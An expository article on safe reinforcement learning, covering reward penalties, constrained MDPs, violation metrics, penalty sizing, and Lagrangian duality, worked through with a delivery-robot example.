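# Safe reinforcement learning by reward shaping and constrained policy optimisation, and the danger of the early training phase

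## What does it mean for a reinforcement learner to be safe, and at what point in training?

In reinforcement learning, a program called the agent learns to make a series of decisions by trying actions in an environment and receiving a score for the results. Safe reinforcement learning deals with tasks in which some of the actions an agent might try would do harm. Designers usually handle this in one of two ways. They subtract points for harm from the score, which is a form of reward shaping, or they leave the score alone, set a separate limit on harm, and search for the best behaviour within that limit, which is constrained policy optimisation. Both methods have trouble at the start of training, because an agent that begins with no knowledge of harm learns about it largely by causing harm.

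Training proceeds in steps. At each step the agent observes the state of the environment (where a robot is, say, and what stands in front of it) and chooses an action. The environment moves to a new state, and the agent receives a reward, which is a single number. The rule by which the agent chooses is its policy, π for short. In modern systems the policy is usually a neural network that gives each available action a probability. One run from a starting point to an end point is an episode, and the sum of the rewards over an episode is the return. Designers often discount later rewards, multiplying a reward that arrives t steps ahead by γ^t, where γ is a number a little below 1. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 10 three steps from now counts for about 7.3. Since chance plays a part both in the policy and in the environment, the learner tries to raise the expected return, the average over many episodes:

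J(π) = E[ r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … ]

A reinforcement learning agent isn't given the correct actions, so it has to find out which ones earn reward by trying them, including some that don't. This is called exploration, and early in training, when the agent knows nothing, it can amount to acting at random. OpenAI's *Safety Gym* (2019), a post announcing a set of simulated test environments, gives the example of a robot arm in a factory that learns to assemble widgets. At first the arm might flail about, and it could hit someone working nearby. This is easy to prevent by putting a barrier around the arm or cutting the power when a person comes close, but OpenAI doubted that such fixes would always exist for systems that work in a wider range of conditions.

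Most of the successes of reinforcement learning so far have come from simulators, where an agent's early mistakes hurt nobody. Ray, Achiam and Amodei, who introduced Safety Gym in *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, expected that to change for problems such as interaction between AI systems and people, where a good enough simulator is hard to build. The agent must then gather the experience it needs to learn without doing unacceptable harm, a problem they call safe exploration.

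### Costs, limits and feasible policies

To say anything exact about harm, the designer needs to measure it. The usual device is a second signal alongside the reward, called the cost. In Safety Gym, by default, the cost is 1 at a step where the robot does something unsafe, such as entering a hazardous area, and 0 otherwise. The cost return adds up the costs in the same way that the return adds up the rewards:

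J_C(π) = E[ c₀ + γc₁ + γ²c₂ + … ]

With γ = 1 and a cost of 0 or 1 per step, this is just the expected number of unsafe steps in an episode. The designer then picks a cost limit d, the largest cost return that is acceptable. A policy whose cost return is no higher than d is feasible, and the task becomes:

maximise J(π) subject to J_C(π) ≤ d

A decision problem with this structure is called a constrained Markov decision process, or CMDP. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action, not on how the agent got there. A CMDP can have several costs, each with its own limit. The mathematician Eitan Altman worked out the theory in a 1999 book, and the formulation has hardly changed since. *Constrained Policy Optimization* (Achiam, Held and colleagues, 2017) and *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues, 2026)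 state essentially the same problem.

A small example makes the definitions concrete. A delivery robot makes one choice per episode, between a short route and a long one. The short route earns a reward of 10 and carries a 0.3 probability of one collision. The long route earns 4 and has no collisions. The reward is the same whether or not the robot collides, and each collision has a cost of 1. The limit is 0.1 expected collisions per episode. The policy comes down to a single number p, the probability of taking the short route, so:

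- expected return: J = 10p + 4(1 − p) = 4 + 6p
- cost return: J_C = 0.3p
- feasible policies: 0.3p ≤ 0.1, which means p ≤ 1/3

The best feasible policy chooses at random, taking the short route with probability one third, and earns 6 on average. This randomness is a general feature of CMDPs. Kushwaha and colleagues explain that mixing actions is sometimes the only way to meet a limit exactly, because any fixed choice would either break the limit or earn less reward than it allows. The robot does not have the figure 0.3 when training starts, so it would have to learn it from collisions, or somebody would have to supply it.

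### Where the two approaches belong

Reward penalties and cost limits can both be seen as changes to the agent's objective. *A Comprehensive Survey on Safe Reinforcement Learning* (García and Fernández, 2015) divides the field into methods that change the objective and methods that keep it but change how the agent explores, for instance by starting it off with demonstrations, letting a teacher step in, or using a measure of risk to choose which actions to try. The first branch includes constraints as well as objectives of the form "return minus a weight times risk", which is the general form of a penalty. García and Fernández acknowledge that constraints could arguably go elsewhere, since the return being maximised is still the same, and that the branches overlap, because an agent with a different objective will also explore differently.

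The classification matters for the early phase of training, before the agent knows enough about costs to keep within its limit. A new objective changes what the agent is looking for, but is not enough for an untrained agent to know where the danger is. García and Fernández list the failure to prevent fatal consequences in the short term as a drawback of constraints, and they describe most exploration methods as blind to the risk of actions.

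Their definition also leaves the timing open, since it requires safe reinforcement learning to respect safety constraints "during the learning and/or deployment processes". Eleven years later, Kushwaha and colleagues write "during training and deployment". An algorithm that respects the constraints in only one of these phases meets the first definition but not the second, and much confusion comes from people calling an algorithm safe without saying which definition they mean.

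### Four requirements that share one name

The CMDP fixes which policies are acceptable. As Ray and colleagues note, it does not by itself supply a way to explore within the limit, or even a way to judge whether an agent has done so. At least four different requirements go by the name of safety:

1. The final policy is feasible. After training, J_C(π) ≤ d.
2. Every policy used in training is feasible. J_C(π) ≤ d holds for the starting policy and after each update.
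3. Every episode stays within the limit. The costs that actually occur in an episode never add up to more than d.
4. No unsafe step ever occurs. The cost is 0 at every step.

An algorithm can produce a safe final policy and still do harm during training. *Safe Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes such an algorithm and proves its safety guarantees. The algorithm begins with an estimation phase, in which any policy it runs may be unsafe. After that phase, with high probability, every policy it runs is safe, and so is the policy it returns. The total violation is at most a constant times the length of the estimation phase, however long training continues. This is an excellent guarantee for someone who buys a robot trained this way, but it offers little protection to someone who works beside the robot during the estimation phase.

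Fewer algorithms guarantee safety during training than after convergence. In *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024) tabulate which well-known algorithms have each guarantee. Of the eighteen listed that learn by interacting with an environment under an expected-cost limit, twelve are marked as having neither guarantee, five as having one only after convergence, and one, the DOPE algorithm of Bura and co-authors, as having both. CPO is among the twelve, although Achiam and colleagues, who introduced it in 2017, claim that it nearly satisfies the limit at each update, so not every row of the table should be treated as settled. Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues (2026) nonetheless support the general pattern, writing in *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* that the standard constrained methods, including CPO, generally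 do not guarantee that the limit holds throughout learning.

Even if an algorithm kept every policy in training feasible, the delivery robot could still have collisions. With p = 1/3, its policy is feasible and has exactly 0.1 expected collisions per episode, so it would have about 100 collisions over 1,000 episodes. Each episode with a collision has a realised cost of 1, ten times the limit, but the limit applies to the average and so allows one such episode in ten. Lowering p makes collisions less frequent, but any p above zero permits some. Only p = 0 satisfies the requirement in every episode, and it earns 4, whereas the best feasible policy earns 6. Wachi and colleagues observe more generally that requirements that hold with certainty usually give more safety but less reward.

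An expected-cost limit is still worth something for individual episodes. Wachi and colleagues give the standard inequality, for undiscounted costs of 0 or 1:

P(at least one unsafe step) ≤ E[number of unsafe steps]

A limit of d = 0.1 expected unsafe steps per episode also caps the chance of an episode with any unsafe step at 10%. Once d reaches 1, the cap is uninformative because every probability is at most 1. A robot allowed an average of 25 unsafe steps per episode could have at least one in every episode.

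The inequality does not hold in reverse either, so a low probability of harm does not guarantee a low expected cost. Suppose a robot gets stuck in a hazard in 1% of its episodes and spends 50 steps there each time. Its expected number of unsafe steps per episode is 0.5. The robot would meet a rule that allowed a 10% chance of harm per episode but exceed a limit of 0.1 on expected cost. Mestres and colleagues make this point for robotics, where the natural specification is often a bound on the probability of a collision during an episode. They note that a suitably chosen cost limit can imply such a bound but is not equivalent to it.

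For the delivery robot, keeping every episode within the limit and having no unsafe step at all come to the same thing, because one collision already exceeds 0.1. With a looser limit they come apart. If a robot arm may have five unsafe steps per episode and has three, it has kept to its limit and has still been unsafe three times. Wachi and colleagues show how a limit on the total can become a rule for each step: keep track of the budget that remains, and require that the next cost not exceed it. After three unsafe steps the arm has two left. (This only helps an agent that can tell in advance what the next step will cost.)

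One intermediate requirement, used in *Instance-Dependent Regret for CMDPs with Step-Wise Constraints* (2026), limits the expected cost at each step, so that a very cautious step cannot make up for a dangerous one earlier in the same episode. The algorithm may still violate this limit during exploration, but the theory bounds the total size of the violations. Studies of settings such as planetary exploration or healthcare are typically stricter. According to *Safe Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2023), they typically require the agent to meet its safety constraint at every time step, with the aim of keeping it safe even while it is still learning.

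### How to score safety during training

Most algorithms break their limit at some point in training, so comparing them requires a measure of how badly they broke it. The simplest measure, used in several early papers on safe exploration, is the number of times the agent entered an undesired state. Ray and colleagues preferred the cost rate, which is the sum of all costs in a training run divided by the total number of steps. Multiplying the cost rate by the average episode length gives the average cost per episode over the whole run. If that average is no more than d, the run met the limit on average.

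Theorists use regret, a term for the total amount by which a learner falls short of some standard over the whole of training. For reward, the standard is the return of the best feasible policy. For safety, it is the cost limit, and two versions of the sum exist. Write π₁, π₂, … for the policies that the learner uses in successive episodes:

- weak violation: the sum of J_C(πₖ) − d over all episodes
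- strong violation: the sum of max(0, J_C(πₖ) − d) over all episodes

In the weak sum, an episode with a very cautious policy contributes a negative number, which can offset an earlier excess. *Exploration-Exploitation in Constrained MDPs* (2020) calls these offsets error cancellations. In the strong sum, each excess counts in full, and *Near-Constant Strong Violation and Last-Iterate Convergence for Online CMDPs* (2026) notes that no future episode can offset it.

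Müller, Alatur and colleagues (2024), in *Truly No-Regret Learning in Constrained MDPs*, point out that a learner that is unsafe in every second episode may have a weak regret of zero, because its errors cancel. Suppose the delivery robot alternates between p = 2/3 and p = 0. The expected number of collisions is 0.2 in one episode, which is 0.1 over the limit, and 0 in the next, which is 0.1 under. The returns are 8 and 4, and their average of 6 matches the best feasible policy. Both weak regrets are therefore zero, even though the robot ran an infeasible policy half the time. Müller and colleagues trace such cancellations to real oscillations in primal-dual methods, which adjust a penalty on cost as they improve the policy. For problems with finitely many states and actions, they also gave the first primal-dual algorithm with a practical running time and a proof that its strong regret grows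 more slowly than the number of episodes.

The cost rate has its own weakness. Ray and colleagues concede that a much longer run could "average away" harm done early in training. We can see the size of this effect by comparing three delivery robots: one that always takes the short route for its first 100 episodes and always takes the long route after that, the alternating robot, and one that keeps to p = 1/3 throughout. All figures are expected values.

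| Score | p = 1/3 throughout, 1,000 episodes | Alternating p = 2/3 and p = 0, 1,000 episodes | Short route for 100 episodes, then long, 1,000 episodes | The same, 10,000 episodes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total collisions | 100 | 100 | 30 | 30 |
| Average collisions per episode | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.03 | 0.003 |
| Weak violation | 0 | 0 | −70 | −970 |
| Strong violation | 0 | 50 | 20 | 20 |
| Average overshoot, as a fraction of the limit | 0 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.02 |

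The robot with the reckless start had three times the permitted collision risk for 100 episodes, yet its average over 1,000 episodes is well inside the limit. Another 9,000 episodes without a collision would cut that average to a tenth, but the number of collisions would not change. The weak violation is even more misleading, because it lets later safe episodes offset the early excess and so shows a large surplus of safety. Only the total number of collisions and the strong violation stay the same as the safe episodes accumulate.

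The last row is based on a newer score from *CRAX* (2026), a benchmark for safe reinforcement learning. The score is the average overshoot above the limit during training, divided by the limit. It is zero only if the method never exceeded the limit, and later caution cannot cancel an early excess. But because the score is an average, extra episodes dilute it just as they dilute the cost rate.

Ray and colleagues would object to using the strong violation in every case, and the table shows that they have a point. They argue that equal sums of cost usually mean equal amounts of harm, so a score should count every cost, not just the part above the limit. The robot that kept to p = 1/3 has a strong violation of zero and 100 collisions, while the one with the reckless start has a violation of 20 and only 30 collisions. Which robot was safer depends on what the designer meant by the limit. If it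 was an acceptable level of harm, the strong violation is the right test of whether training respected it, but if it was just a number that made the problem solvable, the collision count is the less misleading figure. Ray and colleagues also grant that the cost rate cannot distinguish a steady run from one with violent swings, as the first two columns show.

Comparing runs of equal length removes most of the dilution, and Ray and colleagues' rule for ranking agents that satisfy the limit requires it. But the comparison still doesn't show when the harm happened. Neither does a proof that the strong violation grows slowly. Such a proof guarantees that the excess per episode tends towards zero in the long run, but nearly all of the excess could still fall in the first few hundred episodes. To see the early phase, one has to plot the cost return against training time and look at the start of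 the curve. Achiam and colleagues compared methods roughly this way in 2017, by eye, and preferred the curves with fewer or smaller spikes above the limit.

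## How is safety put into the reward, and how large must a penalty be?

Designers add terms to the reward for two reasons, and both practices are called reward shaping. The first is to speed up learning. A robot that earns reward only when it delivers a parcel may wander for a long time before it earns anything, so the designer adds small rewards along the way. The second is to change what the agent ends up doing, which is the purpose of a penalty for harm. The best-known kind of shaping for speed provably can't make an unsafe optimal policy safe.

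### Shaping that leaves the best policy alone

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, asked which changes to the reward leave the optimal policy as it was. Their answer uses a potential, a function Φ that gives each state a number of the designer's choosing. When the agent moves from state s to state s′, it receives an extra reward of

γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Over an episode that passes through s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on, the discounted extras add up to

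[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + …

The term γΦ(s₁) occurs once with a plus and once with a minus, and so does γ²Φ(s₂), and so on down the line. After T steps only −Φ(s₀) and γ^T Φ(s_T) remain. The second of these shrinks to zero in an endless episode if the potential is bounded. In an episode that ends, it is zero if the designer gives every end state a potential of 0. That leaves

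J_shaped(π) = J(π) − E[Φ(s₀)]

The agent's policy does not affect where an episode starts, so every policy loses the same amount and their ranking stays the same. Achiam and colleagues derive the same identity in the appendix to their CPO paper.

We can treat the delivery robot's trip as two steps, one onto the route and one off it at the destination. Suppose the designer knows that the short route is dangerous and gives it a potential of −5, with 0 everywhere else and γ = 0.9. Stepping onto the short route then gives the robot a shaping reward of 0.9 × (−5) = −4.5. Stepping off it gives +5, which one step of discounting reduces to +4.5. The two rewards cancel, and they would do so however low the potential was.

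To guarantee that potential-based shaping preserves the optimal policy, end states must have zero potential. If a crash ends the episode and the designer gives it a potential of −100, the robot is penalised for crashing and no later step cancels the penalty. This looks like potential-based shaping but acts as an ordinary penalty, so it can change the optimal policy.

A potential can help the agent learn sooner. Ng and his co-authors report substantial reductions in learning time, and *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* (Wiewiora, 2003) explains why. It proves that a learner with shaping rewards makes the same updates as one that has no shaping rewards but starts with the potential added to its estimates of future return. The potential is therefore a first guess about which states are good. A low potential around a hazard can steer the agent away from it for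 a while, but learning will eventually override the guess if the reward favours going there.

Ng and his co-authors also proved a converse. Apart from rescaling the reward, any change that doesn't come from a potential may make a worse policy look optimal, unless the designer knows more about the environment. The classic case is the simulated bicycle in Randløv and Alstrøm (1998), *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*. The agent had to balance and reach a goal at the same time, so they rewarded it for progress towards the goal. They didn't penalise it for riding away, so it learned to ride in circles. If each lap brings the bicycle 10 metres closer and then takes it 10 metres back, at a reward of 0.1 per metre of progress, the agent earns 1 per lap. Without discounting, a potential based on the distance to the goal would have deducted that 1 on the second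 half of the lap.

A safety penalty must be able to change the optimal policy, because otherwise it can't correct one that is unsafe. The designer then has to work out what the new optimal policy will be.

### What a fixed penalty does

The usual penalty subtracts a fixed amount λ for each unit of cost, so the agent receives R − λC at every step, where R is the reward and C the cost. Over an episode it maximises J(π) − λJ_C(π). For the delivery robot, which takes the short route with probability p, this is

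4 + 6p − λ(0.3p) = 4 + p(6 − 0.3λ)

The result is a straight line in p, so its maximum lies at one end unless the line is flat.

| Penalty per collision, λ | Slope, 6 − 0.3λ | Best p | Expected collisions per episode | Return before the penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3 | 1 | 0.3 | 10 |
| 19 | 0.3 | 1 | 0.3 | 10 |
| 20 | 0 | any | 0 to 0.3 | 4 to 10 |
| 21 | −0.3 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| 100 | −24 | 0 | 0 | 4 |

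A penalty below 20 does not change the optimal policy. The robot always takes the short route and has three times the permitted number of collisions. With a penalty above 20, the robot never takes the short route, which is safe but gives up 2 points of return that the limit would have allowed. At exactly 20 every policy scores 4, so no fixed penalty makes the best feasible policy, p = 1/3, the only optimal one.

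This happens because the best feasible policy is a mixture of two others. If a penalty makes the agent prefer one of the two, mixing in the other lowers its score, and if the penalty makes the agent indifferent between them, all mixtures score the same. The problem does not arise when the designer wants no collisions, because p = 0 is an endpoint of the line and any λ above 20 will produce it.

The threshold of 20 is the reward the robot gains by taking the short route (6) divided by the extra collisions it causes (0.3). The designer would need to know both numbers. Suppose the designer believes the collision probability is 0.3 and chooses λ = 25 to be safe, but the true probability is 0.2. The threshold is then 6/0.2 = 30, so the robot always takes the short route and has twice the permitted number of collisions. Counterintuitively, a less dangerous route needs a larger penalty.

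Achiam and colleagues tested fixed penalties on a simulated four-legged robot in a task called Ant-Circle. The robot earned reward for running in a wide circle but was supposed to stay within a region narrower than the circle. They trained it with TRPO, a standard algorithm that doesn't handle constraints, using penalty coefficients of 1, 5 and 50. They applied the penalty to the cost plus a learned estimate of the probability of entering an unsafe state soon. With a coefficient of 1, the robot pursued reward and accumulated very high costs. With 5, it kept the cost to a minimum and never learned to earn any reward. CPO, which takes a cost limit as input instead of a penalty coefficient, found a trade-off between reward and cost.

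The jump between coefficients of 1 and 5 resembles the delivery robot's switch at 20, but it may have a different cause. Earning nothing could have been the true optimum with a coefficient of 5, or the robot could have become stuck because it learned to avoid penalties before it learned to run. Achiam and colleagues didn't try any coefficient between 1 and 5, so 2 or 3 might have worked. But finding that value would have meant training the robot repeatedly, and outside a simulator each attempt would do harm.

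### Penalties large enough to rule harm out

A designer who wants to rule out harm, not just limit it, can sometimes calculate a sufficient penalty without knowing how likely accidents are. Thomas, Luo and Ma (2022) did this in *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future* for environments in which every action has a single, fixed result. The designer has to specify which states are unsafe, but not which states lead to them. For example, a car heading for a pedestrian may be going too fast for the driver to prevent a collision. Thomas and colleagues call such a state irrecoverable and assume that harm follows within some number of steps H* after the agent enters it.

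All rewards lie between r_min and r_max. An agent that reaches an unsafe state stays there for good and receives −K at every step from then on. The calculation compares the best that can follow an unsafe action with the worst that can follow a safe one:

- After an unsafe action, the agent gets at most r_max for H* steps and then −K for ever. This is worth [r_max(1 − γ^H*) − Kγ^H*] / (1 − γ).
- After a safe action, the agent can stay safe for ever and gets at least r_min at each step. This is worth r_min / (1 − γ).

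The safe action is therefore better whenever

K > (r_max − r_min)/γ^H* − r_max

Take rewards between 0 and 1 and γ = 0.99. If harm follows within 10 steps, K has to exceed about 0.11. Within 100 steps it has to exceed 1.7, and within 500 steps about 151. The requirement grows exponentially because discounting shrinks a penalty that arrives late. (Paying K at every step for ever is equivalent to a single penalty of K/(1 − γ), so the equivalent one-off fines are about 11, 173 and 15,100.)

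The result concerns the optimal policy, which the agent doesn't have at the start of training. Thomas and colleagues built an algorithm on this result. It learns a model of the environment and simulates a few steps ahead, so the agent can incur some of its penalties in simulated accidents instead of real ones. The algorithm still collects its first data with a random policy.

Penalties are harder to set when outcomes are random. In an appendix, Thomas and colleagues sketch an extension in which an action counts as irrecoverable if its risk of harm is at least p, even under the best behaviour afterwards, and harm then follows within H steps with probability at least q. Their formula gives a usable penalty only if qγ^H is greater than p. But they note that q can't be greater than p, and multiplying q by γ^H makes it smaller, so the condition is never met. This isn't surprising, since an action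 whose risk is just above the threshold is hardly worse than one just below it, and a penalty on accidents affects both almost equally.

Nangue Tasse, Love and colleagues (2023), in *ROSARL*, avoid the threshold. They call a policy safe if it makes the probability of an unsafe ending as low as possible from every state, whatever this costs in reward. Their setting allows chance, has no discounting, and covers only harm that ends the episode. They prove that the optimal policy is safe if the reward for entering an unsafe state is below what they call the minmax penalty:

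min{ R_MIN, (R_MIN − R_MAX) × D/κ }

R_MIN and R_MAX are the smallest and largest rewards. D, the diameter, is the longest expected time to the end of an episode, over all starting states and all policies that are certain to finish. κ, the controllability, measures how much the choice of policy affects safety. For each pair of different policies, there is a state from which their chances of a safe ending differ most. κ is the smallest of these maximum differences across all pairs.

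The formula is easy to justify when the range of rewards includes zero or all episodes are equally long. A riskier policy can then gain at most D × (R_MAX − R_MIN) in ordinary reward, but from at least one state it raises the chance of an unsafe ending by κ or more. If the penalty times κ is greater than the largest possible gain, the riskier policy has a lower expected total reward from that state.

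For the delivery robot, R_MIN = 4, R_MAX = 10, D = 1 and κ = 0.3, so the reward for a collision has to be below −6/0.3 = −20. A trip with a collision would earn 10 without a penalty, so the formula gives a λ above 30, although any λ above 20 is enough. Nangue Tasse and colleagues also claim that any reward above the minmax penalty makes the optimal policy unsafe, but the robot is a counterexample. If a collision earns −15, the short route is worth 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 15 = 2.5 on average, so the optimal policy still takes the long route, which is worth 4. The formula therefore gives a penalty that is large enough, but not always the smallest one that works.

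In one of the paper's own examples, an agent loses 1 point per step and can walk either two steps to its goal or one step into an unsafe state that ends the episode. With no further penalty, it chooses the unsafe state, because losing 1 point is better than losing 2. To change this, the unsafe state has to be worth less than −2, which is exactly the threshold the formula gives. Ending the episode isn't a punishment in itself, and can even benefit an agent that loses points at every step.

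A small κ leads to very large penalties. Suppose the delivery robot has a third route, which earns 5 and has a collision probability of 0.001. κ then falls from 0.3 to 0.001, and the minmax penalty goes from −20 to −6,000. Even the exact threshold for giving up the new route is −995, because the designer wants the robot to sacrifice a nearly certain gain of 1 to avoid a one-in-a-thousand risk. Taken literally, the definition makes κ zero, and the formula useless, whenever two different policies are equally risky. The proof requires only the gap between the safest policy and less safe ones, so this is a flaw in the definition more than in the idea.

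### What too large a penalty does to learning

Making a sufficient penalty a hundred times larger would leave the optimal policy just as safe but make it harder for the agent to find. Suppose a collision is worth −6,000 and the delivery robot makes 100 trips on its third route. The robot has about a 90% chance of avoiding a collision on all of them, in which case the route looks perfectly safe. One collision would lower its average return over those trips by about 60, far more than any difference in ordinary reward between the routes. The robot would need many thousands of trips to estimate the route's average return reliably.

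Nangue Tasse and colleagues varied the reward for entering a pool of lava from 0 to −5 in a small grid world, where a random action replaced the agent's choice a quarter of the time. Small penalties produced unsafe policies, and large ones slowed learning. Thomas and colleagues saw a similar trade-off with simulated robots. When they set the penalty K higher by hand, the agent committed substantially fewer violations but was slower to learn to earn reward. A large penalty can thus reduce harm both during and after training, but the agent takes longer to become useful.

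To avoid choosing the penalty by hand, Nangue Tasse and colleagues let the agent estimate it. Their algorithm tracks the highest and lowest rewards and estimated returns so far, and sets the penalty for an unsafe state to the difference between the highest and lowest estimates (taking κ to be 1). In a Safety Gym task where touching a hazard ended the episode, this gave a much lower failure rate than CPO or a Lagrangian method, but also lower returns. The estimates start at zero and the gap between them widens only with experience, so the penalty is weakest at the start of training.

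### Rewards that depend on predicted cost

A fixed penalty is the same for the first unsafe step of an episode as for the fiftieth, even if the designer would accept 25 such steps. Lagrangian methods address this by adjusting λ during training according to how far the agent is from its limit. Another remedy is to make the reward depend on future cost. In *Safety Optimized Reinforcement Learning via Multi-Objective Policy Optimization*, Honari, Ghafarian Tamizi and Najjaran (2024) train a second network, the safety critic, to estimate how likely the agent is to fail later. The higher the estimate, the less the agent receives for actions that would otherwise earn a positive reward. Entering an unsafe state brings a separate penalty, calculated with the formula of Thomas and colleagues.

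Zhang and Guo (2025), in *Safety Modulation*, tie this kind of scaling to a cost limit. Their safety critic estimates the discounted cost that will follow a given action. The algorithm adds the costs the agent has already incurred in the episode, which gives an estimated total x, and multiplies the reward by a weight:

f(x) = [b^d / (b^d − 1)] × [1 − b^(x − d)]

Here d is the cost limit and b is a constant greater than 1. Zhang and Guo used d = 25 and b = 3. The weight is 1 when x = 0 and still above 0.99 when x = 20. It drops to about 0.67 at 24 and 0 at 25, then to −2 at 26, −8 at 27 and −242 at 30. The agent therefore keeps nearly its full reward until x is close to the limit. Beyond the limit, an action that used to earn reward brings a loss.

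The weight also affects how the policy learns. Because the critic's prediction depends on what the agent will do next, Zhang and Guo add a term to the policy update that pushes directly towards lower predicted cost. When they removed this term, the agent learned to earn reward much more slowly. Because x counts the costs of the current episode, the method is meant to be stricter than a limit on average cost.

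When the reward is negative, multiplying it by a negative weight makes it positive. Suppose a robot receives a reward of −0.01 for each step away from its goal. At x = 27 the weight is −8, so the same step gives a reward of 0.08. A robot that has exceeded its budget can therefore gain reward by moving away from the goal, even if this takes it no further from any hazard. Zhang and Guo justify the formula by its effect on positive rewards. Honari and colleagues use a separate rule for negative rewards, which keeps them from becoming positive.

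Zhang and Guo tested the method on six Safety Gym tasks, with three training runs per task. Costs stayed close to the limit, which can mean slightly above it. Two other methods, one of them Lagrangian, also roughly kept to the limit but earned less reward. CPO and an algorithm with no safety mechanism went far over the limit. Three runs per task are few, but the advantage in reward appeared on all six tasks.

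Zhang and Guo started those runs with a limit of 50, however, and lowered it steadily to 25 over the first 1.5 million of 10 million steps. They did this because an untrained critic predicts costs badly and may penalise the agent for dangers that don't exist, and because an agent that retreats to a safe corner too early may never learn the task. If every episode ran to its full 1,000 steps, this schedule allowed about 19,000 more unsafe steps than a constant limit of 25. When Zhang and Guo kept the limit at 25 throughout, the agent earned less reward early on in one task and much less in a harder one, so they chose to accept part of the harm at the start of training in exchange for more reward.

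## How is safety stated as a constraint, and how do Lagrangian methods enforce it?

To choose a fixed penalty well, a designer has to know how much reward the agent could gain from each unit of harm. With a constrained method, the designer sets only the limit d, and the algorithm works out how to weigh reward against harm. If the designer knows the environment completely and it has finitely many states and actions, a computer can find the best feasible policy without trial and error.

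### A known CMDP as a linear programme

A linear programme maximises a weighted sum of variables while keeping other weighted sums of the same variables within limits. Standard software solves even large ones efficiently. However, the return isn't a weighted sum of the policy's action probabilities, because an action taken now affects which states the agent reaches later, so the formula for the return multiplies many probabilities together.

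The way round this is to change the variables. Let x(s, a) be the share of its time that the agent spends in state s taking action a, with later steps discounted as usual. These shares are the policy's state-action frequencies, or occupancy measure. The return and the cost return are both weighted sums of them, so the CMDP becomes:

maximise Σ x(s, a) r(s, a), subject to

- Σ x(s, a) c(s, a) ≤ (1 − γ)d
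- Σₐ x(s, a) = (1 − γ)μ(s) + γ Σ x(s′, a′) P(s | s′, a′), for every state s
- x(s, a) ≥ 0, for every state and action

Here μ(s) is the probability that an episode starts in s, and P(s | s′, a′) is the probability that action a′ in state s′ leads to s. The second line requires the time spent in a state to match the episodes that start there plus the moves that lead there. The factor 1 − γ makes the shares add up to 1. Dividing x(s, a) by the total for state s gives the policy's probability of choosing a in s. Szepesvári (2020) explains the reduction in detail in *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis*, drawing on Altman's 1999 book.

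The delivery robot makes a single decision, so its frequencies are p for the short route and 1 − p for the long one. The possible policies form a line segment, and at each end the robot always takes the same route. Without a limit, the best point is the end at p = 1. The limit cuts the segment at p = 1/3, which becomes the best point. The same thing happens in larger problems. The corners of the set of possible frequencies are policies that never randomise, and a linear objective always has a best corner. Each limit cuts through the set and can create new corners between the old ones.

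Altman's book includes the result that with n constraints, some optimal policy randomises in at most n states. *Constrained Discounted Dynamic Programming* proves a similar bound for problems with a countably infinite set of states.

Engineers may still prefer a policy that never randomises, because it is easier to account for. But Szepesvári shows that even deciding whether a feasible policy of this kind exists is NP-hard, so no known algorithm can do it quickly for every large problem.

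Szepesvári also gives an example in which the best policy depends on where episodes start, which never happens in an ordinary decision problem. An agent starts on the left or on the right. On the right it has one action, which adds 1 to its reward and 1 to a safety score. On the left it can stay, which adds nothing to either, or move, which adds 1 to the reward and takes 1 off the safety score. Only the first step counts, and the average safety score must not be negative. If all episodes start on the left, the agent must always stay there. If 80% do, it can move in at most a quarter of those episodes, and if half do, it can always move. Because safety gained on the right offsets harm on the left, anyone who cares about safety from each starting point needs a separate limit for each.

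### The Lagrangian and its dual

A learning agent can't write down the linear programme because it doesn't know P, and a robot with a camera has far too many states to list. Lagrangian methods work from estimates of the return and the cost return, which they combine in one expression, the Lagrangian:

L(π, λ) = J(π) − λ(J_C(π) − d)

The Lagrange multiplier λ is never negative and sets the penalty per unit of cost. For a fixed λ, the extra term λd is the same for every policy, so the agent's problem is the same as with a fixed penalty. The term does affect the choice of λ.

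Imagine a game in which one player picks a policy to make L large, and an opponent then picks λ to make L small. If the policy exceeds the limit, the bracket is positive and the opponent can push L down without end by raising λ. If the policy is feasible, the opponent can do no better than λ = 0, which leaves J(π). The first player should therefore pick the best feasible policy:

max over π of [ min over λ ≥ 0 of L(π, λ) ] = the best feasible return

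Lagrangian methods reverse the order of play. They fix a price, look for the best policy at that price, and then improve the price. With the price fixed, the search is ordinary reinforcement learning with the reward r − λc, so any standard algorithm will do. Write D(λ) for the largest value of L at price λ. For the delivery robot,

L = 4 + 6p − λ(0.3p − 0.1) = 4 + 0.1λ + p(6 − 0.3λ)

- For λ below 20, the best p is 1 and D(λ) = 10 − 0.2λ.
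- For λ above 20, the best p is 0 and D(λ) = 4 + 0.1λ.

So D is 10 at λ = 0, 8 at λ = 10, 6 at λ = 20 and 7 at λ = 30. None of these values can be below the best feasible return, because L is at least J for every feasible policy. The dual problem is to find the multiplier that minimises D. Here λ* = 20 gives D = 6, which equals the return of the best feasible policy, p = 1/3, so the difference between them, called the duality gap, is zero. The multiplier λ* also gives the rate at which the best feasible return rises as the limit is raised. Raising the limit from 0.1 to 0.11 expected collisions would let p rise by 1/30 and add 20 × 0.01 = 0.2 to the return.

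The gap is not always zero. If the robot were not allowed to randomise, its best feasible return would be 4, but the smallest D would still be 6. Paternain, Chamon and colleagues (2019), in *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap*, proved that the gap is zero when policies may randomise freely, rewards and costs are bounded, and some policy keeps strictly inside the limit (Slater's condition). The return is not a concave function of the policy, so the usual theorem doesn't apply, and their proof uses the frequencies instead. Any mixture of two policies' frequencies can be produced by a third policy, so each further loosening of the limit adds no more to the return than the one before, which is enough to close the gap. Altman (1998), in *Constrained Markov decision processes with total cost criteria*, had already shown that, under certain conditions, there is no gap between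 the corresponding linear programmes when there are infinitely many states.

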